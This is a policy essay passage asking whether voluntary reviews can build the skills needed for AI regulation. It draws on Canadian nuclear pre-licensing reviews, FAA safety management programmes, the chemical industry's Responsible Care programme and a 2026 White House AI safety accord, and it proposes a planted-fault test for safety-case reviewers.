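Nuclear regulators have reviewed safety arguments before the law required them to decide anything. In Canada, a company designing a reactor can ask the regulator, CNSC, for a "vendor design review" before anyone applies to build one. The vendor pays for the review under a service agreement. CNSC's *REGDOC-3.5.4, Pre-Licensing Review of a Vendor's Reactor Design* states that CNSC does not certify the design, that a licence does not require the review, and that the review's conclusions do not bind the commissioners who grant licences.

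The review covers 19 subjects, including fuel, fire protection and the vendor's research programme. In the first phase, CNSC staff check whether the vendor understands Canadian requirements and is designing the reactor to meet them. This normally takes 8 to 12 months and about 5,000 hours of work. In the second phase, which takes 12 to 18 months and about 9,500 hours, staff look for "fundamental barriers" to a licence, such as a serious safety problem that the vendor has no clear way to solve. In an optional third phase, staff can follow up on particular subjects. World Nuclear News' *Canadian pre-licensing review starts for BWRX-300* gives longer typical times: 12 to 18 months for the first phase and 24 months for the second.

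The first two phases together take 14,500 hours, or about eight and a half years of one person's work. That is roughly 25 times the effort outsiders put into reviewing Google DeepMind's safety case. A review without legal force can therefore be very thorough if somebody pays for it.

The BWRX-300, a small reactor from GE Hitachi, has been through both the optional review and Canadian licensing. CNSC's *Executive summary* dates the agreement for the optional review to December 2019. CNSC staff found several gaps and wanted, for example, more information on how the design would limit the release of radioactive material while workers handled fuel. Nuclear Engineering International's *GE Hitachi's BWRX-300 completes first two phases of design review* reports that CNSC offered the findings as feedback to support later licence applications, such as the one from Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian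 utility.

The utility applied in October 2022 and got its licence to build in April 2025. According to CNSC's *Record of Decision* (2025), the binding stage required the commissioners to be satisfied that the utility was qualified and would adequately protect health, safety, the environment and national security. They held six days of public hearings and considered submissions from 85 intervenors, some of whom received public money to prepare them. They also ruled on five requests to keep documents confidential.

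The commissioners granted the licence with four site-specific conditions. According to Power Magazine, one requires the utility to get the regulator's approval before passing certain "hold points" in the project. The optional review had given nobody practice at writing such conditions or defending them in public.

World Nuclear News reports that CNSC takes findings from the optional review into account when somebody applies for a licence, which makes the technical work quicker. The findings still don't bind anyone. CNSC's staff examine the design and advise, but a separate tribunal of commissioners decides, so the staff can use what they have learnt about a reactor while the commissioners remain free to disagree with them. CNSC gives no figure for the time it expects this familiarity to save.

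The British equivalent is the generic design assessment. A company requests and pays for it before anyone applies to build at a particular site, and the builder still needs a site licence afterwards. The BWRX-300 has been through part of this process too. ONR's *GDA of the GE Vernova Hitachi BWRX-300* (2025) says the nuclear regulator and two environmental agencies began the second step in December 2024. ONR's summary report is dated December 2025, so the step took about a year.

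In the United States, companies can meet the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before they apply and ask for comments on draft technical papers. The NRC usually charges by the hour, and the discussions last as long as the company finds them useful. Comments on a draft are not binding, but if the company later submits a formal "topical report" and the NRC approves it, applicants can rely on that approval and carry the technical findings directly into their applications.

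In 2023, the NRC and CNSC jointly reviewed a paper on the BWRX-300's containment structure and the formal report that followed. Their staff work under different laws but could assess the same engineering together. This is good evidence that technical review is largely the same task in different legal settings.

The Canadian case is much weaker evidence that people can learn to regulate by giving advice. The staff belonged to an organisation that had licensed reactors for decades before they reviewed this one. They brought habits from binding review to optional review, whereas METR's staff would have to move from optional review to binding review. The knowledge that carried over was also about one particular reactor, so much of it may not be transferable.

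Optional review may work well in the nuclear industry partly because compulsory review comes after it. GE Hitachi knew that no utility could build its reactor in Canada without a licence. This gave it a reason to submit honest, detailed documents, since a problem hidden from the regulator's staff in 2020 could have delayed a construction project later. An AI developer that volunteers a safety case today faces no such licensing requirement.

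### How far expert reviewers agree

Reviewers who can't learn from disasters might learn from each other, but only if good reviewers tend to agree. The best recent evidence on AI safety research is not encouraging on this point.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked ten researchers to judge proposals for AI safety research written by an AI model. The researchers had between six months and four years of experience in the field. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5 on their own, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues could then check whether a researcher in one pair preferred the same proposals as the researchers in the other pair.

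Before the discussions, they agreed 53 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Afterwards they agreed 49 per cent of the time, so discussion alone did not help. Agreement was clearly better than chance, at 68 per cent, only when the researcher still felt strongly confident after discussing the proposals.

The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs on which a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimate that experts agree with these verdicts 77 per cent of the time. These are fairly clear cases, so experts would presumably agree less often on an ordinary pair.

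AI models did worse, scoring between about 41 and 60 per cent. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, did only slightly better than chance, and no other model did clearly better than chance. Governments that are short of reviewers can't yet assume that a model can do the work instead.

Some of the disagreements between the researchers had simple causes. In 17 per cent, somebody had misread the proposal, and in 9 per cent, somebody didn't know about earlier work. More often, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work in new conditions (23 per cent), or they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently (21 per cent). A second reading can fix the simple mistakes, but safety cases contain many expectations about future models, and disagreements about those are harder to settle.

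A research proposal is much shorter than a safety case, and one commenter on *TASTE* worked out that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. Reviewers who spend weeks on a safety case should misread it less often and might agree more. But even perfect agreement would not show that they were right, because reviewers who have read the same papers and worked in the same few offices may share a blind spot.

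Models do far better when the task itself shows them the results of their choices. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested them on eight AI research problems with measurable results. The model designed an experiment, saw what happened and designed the next one. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the score of the best human attempt with less than half the computing. The two benchmarks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the contrast is what one would expect if feedback matters as much as Kahneman and Klein think.

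### What non-binding review leaves out

Reviewers without legal power can practise the technical tasks almost in full, but they get much less practice at refusing a release, setting conditions and defending a decision on appeal.

| Task | What reviewers can practise without legal power | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Finding hazards | Making their own list and comparing it with the developer's | Developers who hide a hazard because a licence depends on it |
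| Judging evidence | All of the analysis | Experts whom the company has hired to defend the evidence |
| Asking for more | Knowing what to ask for | Using a power to demand it, and dealing with late or partial answers |
| Refusing a release | Saying what they would have decided | Responsibility for the delay and its cost |
| Setting conditions | Recommending limits and safeguards | Writing conditions that a company can't evade, then enforcing them |
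| Surviving an appeal | Replying to the company's comments | Giving reasons and keeping records that will satisfy a court |

Setting conditions is harder than it looks. If the water-plant company must watch for users who spend weeks on industrial control systems, someone has to decide how many weeks count, how to treat one person who uses three accounts, whether the company must block the user or only tell somebody, and who checks that it has done either. An adviser can leave these details to the company, but a regulator who does so may find that the condition means nothing.

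Reviewers may find it hard to practise refusing a release when their verdict isn't binding. They could publish a dated verdict before each release as if it were binding, which would be a good habit because it would stop them from listing reservations instead of deciding. But a pretend refusal has no consequences for the company, so reviewers never find out whether they would hold firm against a chief executive, a minister and angry customers.

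Being responsible for mistakes may make people more careful about what they claim to know. Kahneman and Klein observe that people in professions with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error seem to appreciate the limits of their expertise. Structural engineers, for example, refer questions to specialists in other materials. Mandatory safety cases would add those consequences, but AI safety would still lack standard methods and clear feedback.

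The missing skills are less specific to AI than the technical ones, and nuclear and medicines regulators already employ people who can write enforceable conditions and defend a refusal in court. A new AI authority could hire some of them to work in teams with reviewers who had learnt to judge safety cases at METR or AISI, so nobody would need every skill from the first day. AISI could also send staff to ONR for a year, where they would see binding decisions without waiting for an AI law. American aviation inspectors had to adapt in a similar way when a voluntary safety programme became compulsory.

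This weakens the practice premise but doesn't refute it. A country could build most of the technical skill without a mandate and borrow much of the legal skill. But its technical and legal specialists would still have to learn to work together, and their first few contested decisions would probably go badly.

### A test with planted faults

Researchers could measure how well different kinds of experience prepare people to review safety cases by planting faults in the cases and counting how many each reviewer finds. Sara Schroter and colleagues used this method in an experiment published in 2008, in which 607 reviewers for the *BMJ* read papers with nine major errors inserted. On the first paper, the reviewers found fewer than three of the nine on average, and training made only a small difference. AI safety reviewers may not be much better.

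A test for AI safety could go like this:

1. A team of experts writes four realistic safety cases, for different developers and kinds of risk, and corrects every fault it can find.
2. The team plants five faults in each case. One might be a sample that is too small, another a hazard missing from the list, and another a test result that doesn't bear on the claim. The catalogue of bad arguments that William Greenwell and colleagues published in 2006, based partly on real safety cases, would suggest others, such as circular reasoning.
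3. It hides the evidence for at least one fault in each case in a file that reviewers receive only if they ask for it.
4. Reviewers from different backgrounds spend a week on each case. They list their objections, then accept the case, accept it with conditions or refuse it.
5. People playing the company's engineers and lawyers dispute every objection, good or bad, and the reviewers say which ones they still hold.

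The scoring has to penalise false alarms, or a reviewer who objected to everything would come first. The team could mark twenty sound passages alongside the twenty planted faults, and score each reviewer on the share of faults they find minus the share of sound passages they criticise. Someone who finds 14 faults and criticises 3 sound passages scores 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55, while someone who finds 18 faults but criticises 14 sound passages scores 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20.

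The fifth step tests whether reviewers keep valid objections under pressure, which non-binding review seldom tests. If experienced outside reviewers find as many faults as nuclear regulators but drop more valid objections, the view that legal force changes the job would be right only about defending objections, not about finding faults. The researchers could also tell half of each group that their verdict is only advice, and the other half that they will have to justify it at a mock hearing. Any difference between the halves would show how much expecting a hearing changes the way people review.

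The test would need a fair number of people. Suppose one group finds 50 per cent of the faults and another finds 65 per cent, and that individual ability varies within each group with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With twenty faults each, the variance of one reviewer's score is about 0.15² + 0.25/20 = 0.035. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of reviewers in each group has to be about

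2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.035 / 0.15² ≈ 24.4,

or 25 people. Two groups of 25, working for four weeks each, would put in almost four years of work. At $300,000 a year that comes to about $1.2 million, well within the range of the grants that Open Philanthropy offered for evaluation research.

Recruiting 25 people would be harder than paying them, since that many could be most of METR's technical staff. With eight people in each group, the test could reliably detect only differences of about 26 percentage points or more.

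Comparing existing staff would also not show what caused any difference in skill. If nuclear regulators did best, it might be because their employers had hired careful people. A better but slower design would randomly assign recruits with no review experience. Some would spend six months reviewing published safety cases, some would run tests at a government institute, and some would work at a regulator that makes binding decisions. Everyone would take the test before and after, with different cases each time. To see whether the skill transferred, the researchers would choose test cases involving a developer and a type of model that none of the recruits had worked on.

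Somebody has to think of a fault before planting it, so a high score would not prove that a reviewer could find a hazard nobody had imagined. Safety cases from past disasters could help test this. The researchers could disguise the Nimrod's safety case, mix it with others from systems that ran safely for decades, and see which reviewers pick it out. Reviewers who recognised the case as the Nimrod's would have to drop out.

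The test would be useful as training even if it found no difference between the groups. Reviewers would learn within days which faults they had missed, instead of waiting 25 years for a disaster to reveal them. A government could start the test before deciding whether to pass a law.

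## What aviation's voluntary programme taught before the mandate

American aviation moved from a voluntary safety programme to a legal requirement, the sequence many people propose for AI. In 2007 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the national regulator, invited airlines and other aviation companies to try a new way of managing safety. It made this compulsory for airlines in 2015 and for charter companies in 2024. Most airlines volunteered before they had to, but most charter companies did not.

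### The four parts of a safety management system

The volunteers agreed to build a safety management system (SMS), which is an organisation's formal system for finding hazards, controlling risks and checking that the controls work. The FAA's *Safety Management Systems for Domestic, Flag, and Supplemental Operations Certificate Holders* (2015), the rule that made an SMS compulsory for airlines, divides it into four parts:

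- Safety policy: the company sets safety objectives and names one "accountable executive" with final responsibility for safety.
- Safety risk management: staff look for hazards, judge how likely and how severe the harm would be, and add controls if the risk is unacceptable.
- Safety assurance: the company uses audits, investigations and confidential reports from employees to check whether the controls work.
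- Safety promotion: the company trains its staff and tells them about hazards.

The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024), the rule that extended the duty to smaller companies, describes an imaginary air-tour company with two helicopters and four pilots. One pilot reports a new power line, not yet fitted with visibility markers, across a canyon on the tour route. The tour company phones the power company and learns that nobody knows when the markers will arrive. It decides that hitting the line would be catastrophic and that the risk is unacceptable, so it changes the route. It then warns every pilot and checks that they fly the new route. The company can keep the record of all these steps in a notebook.

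An SMS concerns how an organisation manages risk, whereas a safety case argues that a particular system is safe enough. If the water-plant company had an SMS, an engineer who thought the eight-hour trial was too short could report this in confidence, and a named executive would be responsible for making sure the concern was dealt with. In a safety case, the company would have to argue that eight hours was long enough. Inspecting an SMS is therefore closer to auditing an AI developer's safety framework than to reviewing a safety case. Aviation is better evidence about how voluntary work becomes compulsory than about safety cases themselves.

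### From pilot project to law

- March 2006: the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets a standard under which its member states must make airlines adopt an SMS.
- 2007: the FAA starts its pilot project, mainly for airlines, though charter companies and repair stations can also join.
- August 2010: Congress orders the FAA to make an SMS compulsory for airlines, with a final rule due by July 2012.
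- August 2014: the SMS Voluntary Program replaces the pilot project.
- January 2015: the FAA publishes the airline rule, known as Part 5, two and a half years late. Airlines have until March 2018 to comply, and all of them do.
- April 2024: the FAA extends Part 5 to charter companies, air tours and some manufacturers. Existing companies have until May 2027 to build an SMS.

The August 2014 date comes from the FAA's *Safety Management Systems (SMS)* (2015), a notice to its inspectors. Later FAA documents put the change in 2015 or 2018.

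From 2006, airlines could foresee a mandate, and from August 2010 they could be almost certain of one. The pilot project for airlines is therefore better evidence of how companies prepare for a law than of how they behave without one. Charter companies had less warning. The FAA designed Part 5 so that it could later cover them, but did not formally propose extending it to them until January 2023. By then Congress had ordered an SMS rule for manufacturers after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, but the FAA added charter companies and air tours on its own initiative.

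### Who volunteered

| Group | Date | Volunteers | Companies or airports in the group | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines in the pilot project | January 2012 | 72 | about 90 | 80% |
| Airlines with a completed plan that the FAA had validated | January 2012 | 17 | about 90 | 19% |
| Airports in a separate set of pilot studies | 2008 to 2011 | 31 | more than 500 | about 6% |
| Design and manufacturing firms | 2012 | 11 | about 3,000 | 0.4% |
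| Charter companies with an accepted SMS | 2021 | 20 | 1,940 | 1% |
| Charter companies accepted or in the process | 2021 | 233 | 1,940 | 12% |
| Charter companies in the Voluntary Program | September 2022 | 126 | about 1,850 | 7% |
| Charter companies in the Voluntary Program | October 2023 | 45 | about 1,850 | 2% |

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the programme in *Aviation Safety* (2012). By June 2012 more than 90 per cent of airlines had joined the pilot project, but only three had reached its last stage, and most small airlines had not begun to build a safety management system (SMS). Participation was a poor measure of progress, because an airline could count as a volunteer for years without having a working system.

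In 2021, 233 charter companies had an accepted safety management system (SMS) or were working towards one, according to figures from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, reported in Aviation Week's *Clay Lacy Announces SMS Voluntary Program Validation*. This fits a common estimate of about 200 companies, or a tenth of the total. But 213 of the 233 were still working towards an accepted SMS.

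The two later figures are hard to reconcile. The FAA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2023) lists 126 charter and commuter operators as participants in September 2022, but the 2024 rule lists 45 in October 2023. The smaller number may cover only companies with an accepted SMS. In AIN's *Tradewind Aviation's SMS Receives FAA Approval* (2023), a charter company that had just won acceptance estimated that it was now in the top 2 per cent, which would be about 37 of the 1,848 charter companies that the FAA counted, according to NAFA's *FAA Issues SMS Rules for Part 135 Operators*. On any of these counts, almost nine in ten charter companies or more did not take part.

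Money probably explains much of the difference. The FAA estimated the initial cost of joining at $31,695 to $69,180. In *Operators Share Updates on Expanded SMS Mandate*, an article from the business aviation trade association NBAA, Mike Ott of Phoenix Air Group says that 54 per cent of charter companies have two or fewer aircraft. A company that size has few flights over which to spread the cost. Some companies said they volunteered to satisfy a foreign regulator or a large client that wanted an SMS, but a small company may have neither. Airlines had more to gain from joining early, because participants in the pilot programme got direct help from FAA staff and a more relaxed timetable than they could expect under the law.

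The NTSB concluded from the low participation that a mandate was necessary. It cited the operator of the helicopter that crashed in Calabasas, California, in January 2020. The company had set up its own SMS but had no documented policy and did not evaluate whether its safety measures worked. The NTSB recommended that it join the Voluntary Program, but the company declined. The case also shows why participation figures understate how many companies had some kind of SMS, and why an SMS that no outsider has checked may not be worth much.

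### What the FAA and the companies learnt

The volunteers influenced the airline rule most directly through its deadlines. Several trade groups argued that three years was too short to build an SMS, but the FAA kept that limit. It already had plans from 24 volunteers, which typically showed that an airline could finish within three years, and no volunteer had asked for longer while drawing up a plan. The final rule also gave airlines six months to submit a plan and twelve to obtain approval. The FAA defended these deadlines as realistic because volunteers had taken about a year on average to complete a plan and get it approved.

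Volunteers also showed how an SMS could work in companies of very different sizes. A third of American airlines had ten or fewer aircraft, while a tenth had more than 270. Large volunteers usually set up a safety committee in each division, with a senior vice president as chair and a working group to handle daily business. In a small airline, the director of safety might do most of the work and call a meeting when a problem came up. The FAA included these arrangements as examples in its guidance. After small businesses objected to the cost, it also wrote into the rule that an SMS must suit the company's size and complexity.

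An FAA table for inspectors lists several ways in which Part 5 was stricter than the pilot guidance. Companies had to define requirements for hazard reporting rather than just encourage employees to report. The rule referred to a single accountable executive instead of the vaguer "top management". Companies also had to specify which behaviour was unacceptable and could lead to discipline. Public comments and ICAO's standards also shaped the rule, so not all of these changes are lessons from the pilot. But they show that a regulator can adopt a stricter rule after running a lenient voluntary scheme for years.

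The FAA's *Airport Safety Management Systems (SMS) Pilot Studies* (2011) describes interviews with airports that tried SMS in separate studies. The airports found it useful to compare what they already did with what an SMS requires, and many discovered that they could build on their daily inspections and emergency plans. They reported better communication and found the workload manageable, but they worried about the cost. They also asked for templates, checklists, and an explanation of why the FAA's airport, airline and air-traffic offices seemed to have incompatible requirements.

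The interviews were informal, and most of the airports had federal grants to help them take part, so the work may have seemed more manageable to them than it would to an airport paying the full cost itself. GAO reports that 35 per cent of participating airports planned to hire more staff for their SMS. Still, many of the airports shared their manuals, plans and comparisons, and the FAA posted them in a public file so that other airports could copy what worked.

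The FAA issued its final airport rule in February 2023, more than a decade after the first studies. It had proposed to cover every certificated airport, but the final rule applies only to busier airports and those with international flights.

Clay Lacy, a charter company, spent two years bringing its SMS up to the Voluntary Program's standard. Using the upgraded system, it identified the risk of a lithium battery overheating and catching fire during a flight, so it put containment bags on its aircraft and trained its crews to respond. Airlines and airports in the pilot projects told GAO that they had found gaps in their internal audits and training. Some also reported fewer injuries, less damage to aircraft and lower insurance costs.

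A 2012 law protects voluntarily submitted safety information from public records requests. When the 2024 rule required companies to report certain hazards to whoever could best address them, several companies asked whether the protection would still apply. The FAA answered that it does not cover reports required by law, although the agency would still redact trade secrets and confidential business information. A company that mainly fears publicity may therefore tell a regulator more when reporting is voluntary than when it is compulsory.

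### What the inspectors still lacked

Each American airline has a team of FAA inspectors, and many of these teams had worked with the plans of airlines that volunteered for the pilot programme. When airlines doubted in 2010 and 2011 that the FAA could handle about 90 plans at once, the agency cited this experience as a reason not to expect long delays.

The January 2015 notice contains practical advice that a regulator might not think of before handling real plans. Inspectors should be wary of a plan in which every part of the SMS falls due just before the deadline, because they would have no time to evaluate it all. They should give informal feedback while an airline is still writing its plan. A specialist FAA office had to review each plan before the local team could approve it, which should have made decisions more consistent.

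GAO was much less impressed with the FAA's readiness. Five years into the pilot, the agency had not assessed which skills its staff lacked, though its officials said an SMS required skills that some employees did not have and could not always learn through training. It needed more people who could analyse safety data and spot hazards before an accident. Airlines also feared that inspectors in different offices would interpret the same requirement differently, a long-standing complaint about the FAA.

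When the airline rule came out in 2015, the FAA was still training inspectors and designing further courses on how to assess an SMS. Charter companies and their trade groups raised the same concerns before the 2024 rule. They thought the agency had too few inspectors, too little expertise and inconsistent guidance. The FAA replied that it was still preparing its staff and had updated its guidance.

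Low participation may have made this worse. If only 20 of 1,940 charter companies had an accepted SMS in 2021, most inspectors who oversaw charter companies had probably never taken one through the full process. A voluntary programme trains only the officials who work with volunteers, but a mandate requires all officials to have the same skill.

### Why acceptance did not count as compliance

Before the airline rule, Delta and several trade groups asked the FAA to treat participants in its pilot programme as compliant, or at least give them credit for their progress. The FAA refused to exempt them because a system that followed the pilot guidance might not meet every requirement of Part 5. A volunteer had to compare its SMS with the new rule and submit a plan for closing any gaps. Because of its earlier work, it could submit a shorter plan and did not have to repeat the analysis where nothing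 had changed. The FAA gave no automatic credit for private certificates, such as those for ISO quality standards, because it had not reviewed the systems behind them.

Under the 2024 rule, an existing charter or air-tour company has to submit a "declaration of compliance" stating that it has built an SMS that meets Part 5. According to Avi-Go, an acceptance letter from the Voluntary Program does not exempt a company from the rule.

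An acceptance letter records the FAA's judgement that a company's SMS met the programme's standard at the time. In the declaration, the company itself states that it meets the present law, and inspectors can hold it to that statement from the day it is submitted. An acceptance letter from 2022 also could not show that a company met any of the requirements added to the law since then. A company now has to warn others about hazards that they are better placed to deal with, investigate the warnings it receives, and adopt a code of ethics that makes safety its highest priority.

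Volunteers had less time to adapt. The FAA's *Significant Changes to Part 5* gives programme participants twelve months to meet the new requirements. According to the FAA's *Safety Management System (SMS)*, the deadline for participants with an accepted SMS was May 2025, two years earlier than for a charter company that had never volunteered. The shorter deadline was not unreasonable, because volunteers had much less left to do. But a company deciding whether to join the next voluntary programme might notice that the companies that waited got more time.

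### Whether the volunteers became safer

The FAA believes that an SMS prevents accidents, but its evidence comes mainly from reviewing past accidents to judge whether an SMS could have helped. For the airline rule, it identified 123 accidents over ten years with causes that an SMS could have mitigated. It estimated the rule's benefits at $205 million to $472 million over ten years, against costs of $224 million. At the low end of that range, the rule would cost more than it saved, even without counting the cost of fixing any hazards that airlines found.

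The FAA described the benefits of its 2024 rule but did not quantify them, and it called the evidence from volunteers "anecdotal". One participant said that managers now acted on high-risk problems within hours, and another reported a substantial drop in the main risks it tracked. In 2012, GAO found that the FAA had no performance measures to show whether safety management systems improved safety, and recommended that it develop some. A regulator that wants to learn from a voluntary programme should decide what to measure before anyone joins.

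Even good accident records would not show whether a safety management system (SMS) prevents accidents, because companies decide for themselves whether to join a voluntary programme. A company that joins probably already has a careful safety director and money to spend on training. If it then has fewer accidents than its competitors, the SMS may have had nothing to do with it.

There were also too few volunteers to study. Charter companies had 215 accidents from 2015 to 2019, or 43 a year. If the 20 companies with an accepted SMS in 2021 were average in every other way, they could expect

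20 × 43 / 1,940 ≈ 0.44 accidents a year.

Even if an SMS halved that figure to 0.22, which is optimistic, researchers would need roughly fifty years of records to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

The mandate offered a better opportunity to test whether an SMS reduces accidents. The FAA could have chosen half of the charter companies at random and given them a deadline two years before the rest. With more than 900 companies in each group, an SMS that halved accidents would probably have produced a detectable difference by the second deadline. Random selection would also have avoided the bias that arises because volunteers were more careful to begin with. Some trade groups asked for a phased introduction for other reasons, but the FAA gave everyone an extra year instead.

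### Five developers instead of 1,850 charter companies

The comparison between airlines and charter companies suggests that a voluntary programme for AI would work better if a legislature had already set a date for the mandate, because companies would have a reason to join and the regulator could use their experience to write the rules. This only partly supports the compulsion premise, because AI has perhaps five frontier developers and officials could speak to all of them in a week. Developers such as OpenAI and Google can also easily afford the work, whereas the cost may have kept a charter company with two aircraft out of the FAA's programme. Low participation among charter companies is therefore weak evidence that AI developers would refuse, but each refusal would matter far more. The FAA could still learn what most airlines needed if one of 90 stayed out, but if one of five AI developers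 did, it could be the company with the most dangerous model. A regulator with only five volunteers would also struggle to tell which lessons applied beyond a single company, and could hardly publish an example without revealing whose it was.

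## Whether voluntary tests and documents lend unearned trust

The FAA refused to treat its own acceptance letters as proof that a company complied with the later law. Other people may trust such letters more than the FAA did. When the charter company Tradewind won acceptance in the voluntary programme, a trade magazine reported that its safety system had received "FAA Approval". A passenger could take this to mean that the agency had vouched for Tradewind's flights, when it had checked how the company manages hazards.

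Legitimation of this kind takes four steps, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Someone produces a limited test or document. The original shows what it covered, provided that outsiders can read it.
2. The limits drop out when a company, politician or journalist cites it. To show this, a researcher has to compare the citation with the original.
3. Readers take it as approval. The only way to find out is to ask them, ideally in an experiment that gives different people different wording.
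4. Pressure for stronger checks falls. A researcher would have to show that buyers stopped asking questions, or that legislators dropped a bill they would otherwise have passed.

The process can stop at any of these points. A reporter may put the limits back, for instance, or legislators may carry on regardless.

### What companies claimed and what testers found

In October 2024 Anthropic announced an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and said that the American and British government institutes had jointly tested it before release. The announcement did not include the results, which the institutes published in a report about four weeks later. When the American testers attacked the model's built-in safeguards with publicly known tricks, in most cases the model answered requests it should have refused. The institutes called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

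Anthropic claimed only that the testing had taken place, which was true. But a customer who read the announcement in October would probably have counted the tests in the model's favour, even though the result on safeguards was closer to a warning.

When California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI cited independent reports in its defence. It did not say that the reports had found its systems safe. But the only outside investigation of the hack had been the six-day visit on OpenAI's terms, and few people who hear "independent report" will imagine an inquiry that narrow.

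Better evidence exists on how people understand official decisions on medicines. Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin surveyed about 2,900 American adults for *Communicating Uncertainties About Prescription Drugs to the Public* (2011). They found that 39 per cent wrongly believed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved only "extremely effective" drugs, and 25 per cent wrongly believed it approved only drugs without serious side effects. FDA approval follows a compulsory review, so people can read too much into mandatory checks as well, and there is no reason to expect them to be more careful with the word "tested".

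### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. The industry's main trade association responded in October 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution.

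Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. The codes told companies to reduce waste but not by how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each year the chief executive signed the company's assessment of its own progress, and no outsider had to check the assessment. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

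King and Lenox suspected that such a programme could act as a "smoke screen". When companies all adopt the same codes, outsiders can't see which of them are serious, as they could if each company responded to public anger in its own way. After an accident, a company can also point to its membership as proof that it took care. The smoke screen works only while outsiders find it hard to measure what the company does.

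American factories had to report their toxic emissions by law, whether or not they belonged to the programme. King and Lenox could therefore compare members with non-members, using data on 3,606 chemical plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry, and calculated

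relative emissions = actual emissions − predicted emissions.

A plant with a positive score was dirtier than similar plants. King and Lenox combined each company's plant scores into one company score and tracked how it changed.

Members tended to be larger and better known than other chemical companies, and to pollute more than others of their size and branch of the industry. After the programme began, they did not improve faster than non-members. In the simpler analyses they improved more slowly, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. The study is good evidence that the programme did not speed up members' progress, and weaker evidence that it did harm. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. Non-members began improving faster after 1990, while members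 continued at their earlier pace.

If careless companies are more likely than careful ones to join a programme, membership can mislead customers even if nobody lies. Suppose 40 of 100 careful companies join, and 60 of 100 careless ones. A customer who picks a member at random has a 40 per cent chance of getting a careful company, compared with 50 per cent when picking from all 200.

However, King and Lenox found no sign that heavily polluting companies rushed to join for protection. Many members had belonged to the trade association before the programme existed. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly than other companies did, which would have made them look more polluting. The study did not measure whether the public trusted members more or campaigned against them less. It shows that membership was a poor guide to performance, but it does not establish the "smoke screen"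 explanation, though that remains plausible.

### When promises are more than symbolic

Voluntary programmes can work better than this. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied a sample of American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to see which of those that promised to regulate themselves went on to comply better with the law. Facilities were more likely to keep their promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had promised without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep it.

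Short and Toffel think that some organisations want to behave well, and that regulators can strengthen or weaken this motive. But they conclude that self-regulation cannot replace traditional enforcement. The Clean Air Act already imposed binding duties on every facility in their sample, and inspectors enforced them.

Customers can help monitor whether certified companies comply with a standard. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied companies in China with certificates for ISO management standards. The companies chose how fully to comply based partly on whether their customers monitored them and would punish a failure. Two companies with the same certificate could therefore differ a great deal in how fully they complied.

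King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body that one scholar credits with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had few members and the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It twice gave the NRC its assessment of a member, and in one of these cases the NRC ordered a shutdown.

AI developers have no regulator of that kind in the United States. Short and Toffel's result on poor compliers is also discouraging, because the developer with the worst safety record is the one whose promises matter most. If its published documents look like everyone else's, outsiders may not notice that it has stopped keeping its promises.

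### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of controls for companies that train and deploy frontier models. The accord gave no dates for these controls, but the companies agreed dates with officials on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them in full.

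| Layer | What each company should do | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and prevent unintended hacking | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
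| External auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord created no legal duties, and Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. "Morally binding" was Trump's phrase. He also told reporters that it is very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models, even though six companies endorsed outside audits that day.

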